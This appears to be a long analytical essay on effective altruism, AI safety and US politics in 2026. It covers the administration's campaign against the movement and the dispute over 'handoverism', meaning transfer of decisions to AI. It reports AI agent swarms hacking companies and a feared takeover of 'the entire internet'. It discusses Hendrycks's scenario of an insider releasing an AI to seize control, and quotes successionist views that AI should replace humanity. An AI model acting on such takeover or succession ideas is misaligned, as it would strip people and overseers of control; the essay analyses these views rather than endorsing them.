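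One reply to Barnes argued for more overlap between AI safety and effective altruism. Most alignment work is about how AI can serve human interests, and effective altruists who have worked on animal welfare are well placed to ask how it could serve the other 70,000 or so vertebrate species. A separate field of machine learning researchers might never consider that question. This is a real drawback of separation, but people can move between the two fields without merging them.

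By 2025 the argument had moved on, because many people had separated already. Former effective altruists were describing themselves simply as people who worked on AI safety, and some local groups had taken neutral names. The label and the priorities did not always change together:

| Who | What happened to the label | What happened to the priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaders | Declined it in interviews | Kept their giving pledge and went on hiring from Open Philanthropy |
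| Open Philanthropy | New name, though the old one hadn't mentioned the movement | Same mission, and still funds the movement |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers charity | Still teaches effective altruist ideas | Made AI its focus in 2025 |
| Some local groups | Replaced it with a neutral name | Some kept the same causes, and others turned to AI safety |

80,000 Hours shows the clearest change of belief. It used to help people compare causes and has now largely settled on one, though the head of its web programme thinks it should still encourage readers to join the effective altruism community. Anthropic's leaders have mostly changed how they talk, with little visible change in what they do.

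Some effective altruists fear that changing an organisation's name will eventually change its beliefs. An organisation that wants influence might drop the moral language and hire well-connected people who don't share its original concern. The staff who care most about extinction would then leave, which would move the organisation further from its original aims. By the time it has enough influence to reduce existential risk, it may no longer want to. These effective altruists complain, for example, that a popular introductory course on AI safety covers discrimination, copyright and exploited workers before the danger of catastrophe, and that some graduates seem not to have heard of existential risk. AI ethics researchers have complained for years that safety research leaves out exactly those harms, so they would see the same shift as progress.

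### What hiding the tie costs

The other objection to leaving quietly is that people notice. burner2 suggested that Anthropic's leaders could say that many of their staff were motivated by the movement's principles, and did not ask them to call the company an effective altruist organisation. The facts the leaders had avoided were easy to check. Anthropic also makes claims that outsiders can't check, such as how its unreleased models behave. A reader who catches it being evasive about something trivial has a reason to discount those claims too, as burner2 reported doing.

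Openness about the tie also matters because it can create a financial conflict of interest. If effective altruists expect Anthropic's shareholders to fund their causes, they have a motive to go easy on the company and be harder on OpenAI. One commenter said that, for the same reason, he would not treat the movement as a credible judge of cryptocurrency or of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Policymakers reading an AI safety group's proposal can allow for such a conflict only if they know about it.

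Each person who drops the label may also make things worse for those who keep it. If the most respected people leave first, the movement looks less impressive to the public, and the next person has a stronger reason to leave. Some forum members blame the movement's poor reputation on people dropping the label out of caution, as well as on FTX. Their argument doesn't oblige anyone to stay, and people who no longer agree with effective altruists can say so. One commenter asked only that such people admit they used to belong and explain what changed.

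The Anthropic employee who commented on the thread said he would not have given the answers his colleagues gave, and he thought those answers were misleading when read in isolation. In partial defence of his colleagues, he added that a journalist looking for the most damaging thing a person has ever said will usually find something.

Nobody in these arguments knew how much the effective altruism label put people off. One commenter guessed that about 20% of people in technology had heard of effective altruism and that most of those rarely thought about it. Another thought the figure was much higher among AI workers in Silicon Valley. A proper test would show the same safety proposal to two groups and tell only one of them that effective altruists wrote it. Zachary Robinson, who served on Anthropic's trust, told AFP in November 2026 that the movement was "on an up right now" and cited attendance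 at its New York conference the month before, though people who travel to such a conference are among the least likely to be put off by the name.

The genetics researcher Nadav Brandes said he had found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major cause for effective altruism, but had since decided that he was "totally wrong". For him, AI safety had made effective altruism look strange, rather than the other way round. By then US officials were attacking both together, and an organisation's choice of name did little to protect it.

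## The US government's campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the Trump administration began to blame effective altruism for the fear that AI might destroy humanity. Officials had already criticised AI safety and fought with Anthropic over a contract, but now they were attacking a philosophy most Americans had never heard of. The attacks began within a week of public warnings from AI company staff and from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

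### Fellowships, institutes and a contract

The complaint that a small, well-funded network steers AI policy predates the campaign. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention towards extinction and away from the harms AI was already doing. AI ethics researchers had already made much the same criticism of safety research.

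In 2025 Britain and the United States took the word "safety" out of the names of their institutes for testing AI models. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. British ministers wanted their institute to concentrate on crime and national security and to leave bias and free speech alone, so the harms they dropped were mostly those that AI ethics researchers study. The US commerce secretary presented his change as a way to free innovators from regulation.

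Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy for Americans being less optimistic about AI than people in China. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits. The polling gap is almost no evidence of the grants' effect, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including what their newspapers may print.

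The dispute with Anthropic began over a contract worth roughly $200 million. The Department of War (the administration's name for what is legally the Department of Defense) wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who pressed the demand, said a company could not sell AI to the department and then not let it "do Department of War things".

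Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant for foreign adversaries, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026). He also mocked the company's "defective altruism". His complaint that effective altruists used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military seems to come from the same dispute, although journalists repeated it in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, apologised in March for a leaked memo in which he called OpenAI's rival deal with the department "safety theater". The effective altruist label explained little about the dispute, because a company can refuse to build autonomous weapons without holding any view about the far future.

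In May the administration came close to adopting a safety measure itself. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model so alarmed the White House that officials considered reviewing the most advanced models for 90 days before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that this was far too long, and Trump weakened the plan.

### The warnings of September 8 to 12

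On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before 2030. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage that gives large models most of their abilities, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026).

Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic backed him that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight, said that more senior employees were generally more worried. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had issued their own warnings days earlier.

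Sacks also co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors. On September 11, he and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the coming elections and with competition from open-source AI.

Amodei published an essay the next day calling for slower development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and an attack in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet". Altman agreed in a post that weekend. He wrote that competitive pressure should not "justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

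### "I am the Hoax Buster"

In Ireland that Sunday, Trump told reporters that people who wanted to slow AI down were a negative force. On Monday, September 14, he posted several messages on Truth Social calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, notes that Trump also claimed China's president had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, without saying where the announcement was made. Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, supported Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

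Trump was inconsistent about whether AI posed any danger. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that it saw some risk in what the company was doing.

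Later that day Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at the *All-In* Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over".

The Department of War blamed effective altruism, while Trump blamed a conspiracy he did not name. At the start of the week, the department's @DoWCTO account posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". According to Scribner, Michael then told Fox News that a "deep-rooted" and "pretty dystopian" ideology lay behind the AI safety movement. By September 17, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing effective altruists as the campaign's enemy.

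Sacks already had a name for the supposed conspiracy, the "Doomer Industrial Complex", adapted from President Eisenhower's warning about the military-industrial complex, the alliance of armed forces and arms makers. He applies it to organisations linked to effective altruism and, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), to former Biden officials. On September 16, Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Torres, who opposes Sacks in most of these arguments, also suspected coordination.

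The longest case against effective altruism came from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a software company that works for the US military. His September 14 essay, *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its believers to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. The Free Press, which published the essay, presented it as a counterweight to several others it had run about AI catastrophe.

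The warnings continued during the campaign. *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai resigned from Google DeepMind that week, saying humanity might be running out of time. Josh Engels said he had left DeepMind's safety team three weeks earlier for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. On September 19, Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and announced he would create an "AI Force".

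### The turn against Amodei

By the following week Trump's allies were concentrating on Anthropic's CEO. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo that was circulating in the White House and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. An outside political adviser to Trump wrote the memo with him in mind as a reader. The adviser claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and ranks "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living".

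The memo names Dario Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network and calls his family's ties to it "The Anthropic knot". The ties are real, but the memo exaggerates his role. Philosophers at Oxford founded the movement, and Amodei was an early supporter and adviser. The memo also lists abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but doesn't directly connect any of them to him.

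Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slower development, so that position cannot explain why Amodei was the target. Curi and Caputo's sources said that his politics and his focus on safety made him an easy foil. He had also fallen out with the administration over the contract. Months earlier, Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting with the president, and White House officials had advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

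The movement's membership also made it an easy target for politicians who want to describe a worry about technology as the hobby of a young, highly educated elite. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, 75% were white, and 68.8% were men. Their average age was 32. Some effective altruists have argued for open borders.

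### From the danger to the person warning of it

Before September, safety advocates and the administration mainly argued over whether AI was dangerous enough to justify slowing down while China did not. Once officials had named effective altruism, they could answer a warning by describing the person who gave it. Sankar opens his essay with Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone. He then discusses the ideology he thinks lies behind such claims, and recalls how Sam Bankman-Fried promised to protect humanity with a fortune he had partly stolen.

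Some conservative coverage of Coxon followed the same pattern. The Daily Wire argued that he was not senior, had no impressive technical background, and "clearly arrived at Anthropic with the idea of quitting in mind". His short time at the company is a fair reason to doubt how well he knew it. But he had worked on the most advanced models for three years, and two senior colleagues had publicly confirmed his account of their beliefs.

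VandeHei and Allen took the warnings seriously but admitted that they were "impossible to validate or appraise", since outsiders could not see the unreleased models. When people ask to be believed because of what they have seen at work, their honesty and interests are part of the evidence. Duncan, a software engineer, similarly argues that the rationalists' history matters because former members are now asking for the public's trust.

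Amodei's essay cited an attack that had happened at another company, so readers did not have to rely only on trust. Anyone could dispute his inference from a hacked company to a takeover of the internet. A critic could argue that defenders will improve as fast as attackers, or that a swarm would run out of computing power, without taking a position on effective altruist causes such as shrimp welfare.

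The label also fits some of the people giving warnings much better than others. Altman is not an effective altruist, and in 2023 many commentators described him as the victim of an effective altruist coup. If he and Amodei were both worried in September 2026, their experience of building the most capable models is a more obvious explanation than a shared philosophy.

### What the speakers stood to gain

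Almost everyone in the argument had money, power or a reputation at stake:

| Speaker | Position in September 2026 | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Fear of AI is a hoax | Has tied his legacy to the AI boom and the stock market it supports |
| David Sacks | The alarm is manufactured | Technology investor; co-chairs the president's science council |
| Jensen Huang | The danger is overblown | Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies buy |
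| Emil Michael | AI safety rests on a dystopian ideology | Former technology executive; wants suppliers to accept the military's terms |
| Shyam Sankar | Effective altruists want control of AI | Palantir sells software to the government |
| Dario Amodei | Development should slow down | Was preparing to sell shares in Anthropic; costly rules could hurt smaller rivals more |
| Sam Altman | Development should slow down | Leads a rival that the same rules would affect |
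| Jacob Coxon | AI could kill everyone this decade | Gained a large audience, but says he quit before his shares vested |

Trump had a particular reason to respond quickly. Spending on AI was supporting the economy, and according to *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), Amodei's essay had sent chip stocks down. Trump had not campaigned on AI in 2024, but by the time of the essay it was central to his presidency. In Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, Alex Conant, a Republican consultant who works with AI companies, calls AI a possible legacy "on par with our greatest presidents".

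The *All-In* investors were also close to power. David Friedberg, another co-host, sat on the science council with Marc Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg, and a third, Chamath Palihapitiya, was among those rumoured to be candidates for AI czar. Sacks had endorsed a midterm election operation with more than $100 million to spend, partly on punishing candidates who favoured tougher regulation. A White House spokesman told Basu that Trump listened to "a variety of opinions", and that his openness to technology leaders had widened America's lead.

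Trump and Sacks gave incompatible accounts of what the AI companies wanted. Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would seek rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks has long said that they want rules that will disadvantage their competitors, which makes sense only if the rules would not bankrupt the companies seeking them. If the rules would bankrupt them, as Trump suggested, the companies were arguing against their own interests, which is usually a reason to believe someone.

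Other critics repeated Emily Bender's 2023 complaint that such warnings advertise the companies' products. That seems an unlikely motive for Anthropic's chief executive, because the company was about to offer its shares to the public and his warnings could frighten investors. Sacks's suspicion is more plausible, because a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a new one cannot. Lawmakers could check his suspicion by looking at which companies a proposed rule covers.

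### Hidden influence

Sankar's best point is that "Americans deserve to know about it", which could lead to a better argument than his comparison with Lenin. Suppose a foundation believes that AI may cause human extinction. It pays the salaries of advisers in Congress, supports the researchers they consult, and funds campaigners who cite the research. A senator may then hear the same view from several people and think they reached it independently. The senator has been misled about how much evidence there is, even if everyone involved is sincere and the view is correct.

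In May 2026 the conservative Breitbart columnist John Nolte attacked an organisation that he said was paying the salaries of 80 journalists. That month the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) looked at Humans First, a group that had called for careful regulation of AI, and asked whether its leader, the longtime Trump supporter Amy Kremer, could be the "witting or unwitting conservative face of a movement launched by Effective Altruists".

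There is good evidence of the funding but less evidence of secrecy. Open Philanthropy announced its grants on its website, where many of its critics found them. That helps journalists more than voters, who will not look up the funding of every expert on television. Advisers and campaigners could address the complaint about secrecy by saying who pays them whenever they give advice. The same rule should then apply to the election operation that Sacks supports and to the author of the White House memo, whom Axios did not name.

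The complaint does not support Sankar's larger claim that effective altruists are trying to seize control of AI from ordinary Americans. Amodei and Altman had asked the president to regulate AI, which would give a bigger role to a government whose leaders Americans elect. People planning to take control of a technology would not normally begin that way.

### Singer's reply and others

Peter Singer, whose work helped to inspire effective altruism, answered the Department of War on October 20 in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026). He restates the thought experiment he published 54 years earlier, in which someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should save the child, even if it ruins a pair of shoes. He thinks people in rich countries are always in that position, because they can pay for malaria nets. He says effective altruists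 have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, and contrasts this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid.

This is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists care more about shrimp than families, but not to the complaint about influence, because a movement can save many lives and still be too powerful in Washington. Singer comes closer to answering that complaint when he argues that effective altruists were right about AI. They had warned a decade earlier that AI systems might not do what people wanted, and in 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. But he overstates the connection by defining "misaligned" as wanting to destroy humanity. The hacks are evidence only of the milder problem most researchers mean by the word.

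Olvera defends the movement by separating it from its most alarmed members, and on this account officials were attacking the wrong group. Only one wing of AI safety thinks AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone, and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, publicly criticised that wing's best-known book. Many newcomers now join AI safety through its own training programmes because they care about AI, not because of effective altruism.

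But critics could use Olvera's suspicion, formed after many conversations, that more people in the alarmed wing believe in a real but smaller danger and express certainty to make others act. If so, those people are misleading the public about their own beliefs, a more serious charge than having an unusual philosophy. This is one member's impression, though, and Hubinger's public figure of "more than 10%" is not an example of such certainty.

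### Critics on the left

Writers in left-wing magazines criticized both the administration and effective altruism. Futrelle, in *The Nation*, describes the administration's theory as a conspiracy theory that had circulated on the right for some time, but also thinks effective altruism's excesses are "far worse" than its gloom about AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, that rich people in Silicon Valley embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Gyauch-Lewis calls the Department of War's post "seemingly unprompted", but it is easier to understand given Hegseth's fight with Anthropic.

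The two magazines and the White House disagree about whom effective altruism serves. Sacks sees it as a means of bringing the technology industry under "Global AI Governance", while Gyauch-Lewis sees it as a way for the industry's owners to keep their wealth with a clear conscience. Each view has supporting cases, since some effective altruists lobby for regulation and others became billionaires, but together these cases count against the idea that the movement only restrains the industry or only excuses it.

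Critics on the left and the right described effective altruism in some of the same terms. During the contract dispute in March, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter of a podcast hosted by Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, refused to side with Anthropic against the Pentagon because "The enemy of my enemy is not my friend". It cited Timnit Gebru's description of effective altruism as "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics" and the movement's interest in rights for robots. Six months later the White House memo also portrayed effective altruists as cultish and preoccupied with machine minds. Despite this agreement, the newsletter wanted stronger protection from AI companies, while the memo's author wanted less regulation.

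### What the polls can and cannot show

Officials had not persuaded most Americans that the danger from AI was a hoax. Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and Singer cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than two-thirds were concerned about the pace of AI development. Forlini says opposition to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began, and asks whether officials had given effective altruism its biggest ever platform.

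It is unclear whether they changed anyone's mind. In May 2023, long before the campaign, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. That is close to 63%, but the questions differ, and "at least a moderate risk" covers anything from mild unease to terror. Measuring a change would require asking the same question before and after the campaign.

Even a measured increase in worry would not show that the campaign had backfired. In the same fortnight, Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay, two people left DeepMind and there was more news of AI agents hacking companies, any of which could have frightened people. The campaign might even have reassured some Americans, so that worry rose less than it would have without it. Researchers could separate these effects with an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's, showing the "Americanism" post to some people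 and not to others.

Singer, citing *The Economist*, also says that most people familiar with effective altruism's principles support it. People who know a philosophy's principles are more likely than others to have sought them out, so their support does not show what the average voter thought of the Department of War's post.

### From September to December

Basu found that people inside the AI companies had a different fear, that warning about catastrophe would come to be seen as opposing Trump. AI safety had support in both parties, and Republicans who shared the concern now had a reason to keep quiet. Humans First shows that some of the president's supporters had been willing to speak up before September. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company also attacked effective altruists, telling Curi and Caputo that their beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

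Anthropic still went public on November 19. Sacks's phrase remained in use after the midterms, and AFP quoted it that month in a report on effective altruists' attempts to repair their reputation. By the end of November, however, the argument was about the movement's intentions rather than its money. Sankar had written in September that effective altruists were united only in wanting to keep ordinary Americans from controlling the future. Two months later, the heads of rival AI companies were arguing over whether people at Anthropic wanted to hand control to AI.

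## The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Transhumanists were asking whether humanity should give way to something greater long before anyone could build a replacement. In one of his earliest writings, Eliezer Yudkowsky called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life" (quoted in Shullenberger, 2026, *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*). He later decided that a badly designed superintelligence would kill everyone, and much of AI safety developed around preventing that. As long as people in the field agreed on this goal, they had little need to settle who should be in charge if they succeeded.

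By autumn 2026 the question seemed more urgent, because many people in San Francisco thought AI systems might be building their own successors within months. If one of those successors were superintelligent and kind, people would have to decide whether to hand decisions to it. Researchers who fear extinction equally can disagree completely about that.

Handover is the deliberate transfer of important decisions from people to AI systems, and support for it came to be called "handoverism". Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, credits the venture capitalist Bill Gurley with bringing the word to a wide audience on November 16, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

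### Four positions that people confuse

The mildest position is that AI should take over particular tasks once it does them better than people. Dario Amodei holds a version of it. Supporters usually cite driverless cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer. Someone can accept this and still want an elected government to decide where the cars may go.

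Letting AI govern is a much larger step. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many rationalists admire, as saying that he would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", provided people were satisfied that it was aligned. Alexander describes five arrangements, including "President Claude" and "Night Watchman", and Teslo thinks he favours the one he calls "God". The philosopher Matthew Adelstein argues instead that AIs able to reflect on philosophy would be more likely than people to answer moral questions correctly. In these futures humans survive, perhaps very comfortably, but AI decides where their civilisation is going. Teslo objects that nobody has explained how we could be sure such an AI was benevolent, or when most of humanity would be asked to consent.

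Transhumanism usually means improving humans through technology. Elon Musk supports it by backing devices that would connect the brain to computers, so that people keep an advantage over machines. This argument competes with the case for handing decisions to AI, because more capable humans would have less reason to give up control.

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence. Its best-known proponent is Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer and Turing Award winner. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Successionists generally argue that humans are one stage in the growth of intelligence and have no special claim to be the last. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly dismissed efforts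 to protect human consciousness from AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense".

Musk first became interested in AI partly to oppose Page, but he has since said that superintelligence reaching the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software, so the comparison gives humanity the role of starting superintelligence. Teslo takes the remark to mean that Musk has accepted that humanity might be replaced. She also reports overhearing people say that humanity's disappearance would be acceptable if something better took its place, though she doesn't think this view is common.

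Confusing these positions makes it easy to exaggerate support for the extreme ones. For example, an engineer who says AI should make more decisions may mean in braking systems, but a critic may take this as an argument for abolishing elections.

### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

Two of the sharpest attacks on handing decisions to AI came from people who worry about AI risk and blame effective altruism for making it worse. One was *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) by Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement on extinction. It appeared on September 9, less than a week before US officials began their own campaign against effective altruists, whom they accused of exaggerating the danger from AI.

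His argument starts from total utilitarianism, which counts the well-being of every sentient being impartially, so a being's species does not matter in itself. To show how demanding this is even among humans, Hendrycks points out that Peter Singer admires a doctor who thought that loving his daughter more than other people's children was a "failure of empathy".

The next premise is that AIs may become sentient and may be able to turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than people can. Philosophers have long used such an imaginary being, called a "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism, because the theory seems to require everyone else to give the monster everything they have. If AIs get more pleasure than humans do from the same amount of electricity, total utilitarianism does imply that the AIs should get it, as long as nothing else is at stake.

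Hendrycks argues that some philosophers are comfortable with this result. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such AIs "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise in which the AIs would receive 99.99% of resources and humans the other 0.01%. Hendrycks thinks the compromise reveals whom Shulman and Bostrom would choose if they could not save both. But somebody who cared only about total well-being would have no reason to reserve a share for less efficient humans, so the compromise is also evidence that Shulman and Bostrom give humans some separate weight. It does not show how much, because the share reserved for humans is so small. A better test would be whether they would still protect humans if doing so required half of all resources.

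Hendrycks has a stronger point about vocabulary. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If humanity died out and happy AIs spread across the galaxy, that would be an hx-risk disaster but hardly an x-risk one. The distinction is useful whichever future one prefers, but it also means someone can sincerely devote a career to reducing existential risk without promising that humans will survive.

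The argument also needs such views to be influential inside AI companies, and the evidence for that is weak. Hendrycks lists some of the marriages, jobs and shared houses that connect Anthropic to effective altruism, but having lived with an effective altruist doesn't show that someone believes in total utilitarianism. He also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's estimates, and someone can think AI will be morally superior without being a utilitarian.

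Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he thinks they could still cause it. If the public voted to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge, a utilitarian employee might regard this as a permanent loss of immense future happiness and release an AI capable of taking control, accepting some risk that humanity would not survive.

To show that this is not far-fetched, Hendrycks quotes Adelstein's case for handing over control and an essay by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, who wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". As Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing rule by AI with rule by a single human, so a reader could agree with Davidson and still prefer democracy to both. Neither quotation is about overriding a vote, and very few people who think they know a better way to run their country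 attempt a coup.

Hendrycks concludes that utilitarians at AI companies are an "insider threat". He suggests that once AI can do most AI research, companies will depend less on particular employees, and the US government should then block the influence of utilitarians. This would be difficult to do fairly, and it would probably miss the person he fears most, a utilitarian planning to defy the public. Hendrycks himself thinks accelerationists in the industry keep quiet about their views, and cites an xAI employee who left the company over his posts about AI philosophy. Such a utilitarian would have even more reason to keep quiet. Requiring several people to approve access to a powerful model would protect better, since it would work against a rogue employee of any philosophy.

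Hendrycks was willing to work with people whose philosophy he condemned. His essay quotes Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, as saying that "staying perpetually anchored to the human form" is counterproductive for anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe. Two months later Verdon signed the Center for AI Safety's statement against Anthropic.

### How effective altruists replied

One member of the Effective Altruism Forum shared the essay in a post titled *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, as an example of an article "in which EA's are fairly stereotyped". The member called Hendrycks well-informed and advised effective altruists to have an answer ready.

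One of several commenters who replied pointed out that a misaligned superintelligence would not maximise anyone's happiness, including that of AIs. A utilitarian who hopes for a galaxy full of happy AIs therefore has to solve alignment first, and has the same reason as everyone else to oppose a reckless race. This is a good reply to the idea that utilitarians would want to hurry, but it doesn't apply to Hendrycks's imaginary vote, which takes place after somebody has already built an AI with utilitarian values.

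Utilitarians can also doubt that AIs will be happy. Filling the universe with AIs would be pointless if they felt nothing, and terrible if they suffered. A utilitarian who is unsure may prefer to keep humans in control, because humans could still change course later.

Other commenters objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality mainly because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes. Slave owners could have rejected impartiality on the same grounds, since it would have required them to free their slaves. The objection is fair, although most people find it easier to see why race should not matter than why the survival of their own species should not.

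Hendrycks's alternative, which he calls Eigenism, was also poorly received. It weights concern for others by how closely one is connected to them, so parents may care most about their own children. People often feel closer to members of their own sex or ethnic group, and one commenter asked whether Eigenism makes sexism and racism correct. Hendrycks says it does not support racism, but according to the same commenter, the paper setting out the theory gives the family dog about 75% as much moral weight as all strangers from other cultures combined.

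### Williams and the humanists

On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, *AI Frontiers* published Connor Williams's call for humanists to take the lead. Like Hendrycks, whose essay also appeared there, Williams wants to restrain AI companies. He argues that effective altruists are badly placed to do this because they have grown too close to the companies and are too open to handing the future to AI. He concludes that people committed to human control should lead instead.

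The ties behind his first reason are well documented, though some effective altruists are among Anthropic's harshest critics.

The second reason depends on how many effective altruists want a handover. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) calls the view "mainstream" in the movement and cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports it. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay, and an estimate formed from conversations depends on whom she happened to meet and what she counted as support. Her essay opens with an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone. He told her "It's not my preferred outcome", but he could see no other option once superintelligence existed, and his greatest fear was that everyone would die. He is predicting a handover, and it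 would be a mistake to count that as support.

Even if both reasons are correct, it is unclear whom Williams's line would exclude. Nate Soares and Yudkowsky have hoped for a transhumanist future, but the halt to superintelligence development they want would keep humans in charge for as long as it lasted. Humanists who excluded them would lose two of the best-known campaigners for that halt.

### What people said in November

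The dispute among companies began on October 22, when Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, gave a lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the AI industry had largely accepted, in a "silent consensus", that AI would surpass people and increasingly control companies and governments. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, and not because they think it is good.

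Ball said he despised this consensus. He argued that its adherents had overestimated how fast AI displaces people. If somebody had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. This is a good reason to doubt their timing, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the eventual outcome. Ball conceded that he could be mistaken. If companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete those run by people, he said, society might have to abandon many "foundational tenets of liberalism".

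Ball was also careful to distinguish his position from transhumanism. In his view, people can use AI to become "a new kind of man, not a transhuman, but a man expanded". Max More might not have seen much difference between the two, but Ball evidently thought the word "transhuman" would put his audience off.

OpenAI published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) on November 18, the day before Anthropic's listing, with a note that the views were Ball's own. Four days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Wang was reacting to an announcement by Levent Alpoge, an Anthropic employee, who said he had guided Claude to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) also quotes Wang as finding it hard to imagine humanity keeping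 control over AI that improves itself without constraint. Sam Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at the DealBook Summit earlier that month.

None of these public statements named Anthropic. The connection came on November 25 from Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported a "common view" inside the company that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The evidence for what Anthropic's staff think is of a different kind from the evidence for what its rivals think:

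| Claim | Who made it | On the record? | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many at Anthropic favour giving some authority to superintelligent AI | People familiar with internal discussions | No | Unknown |
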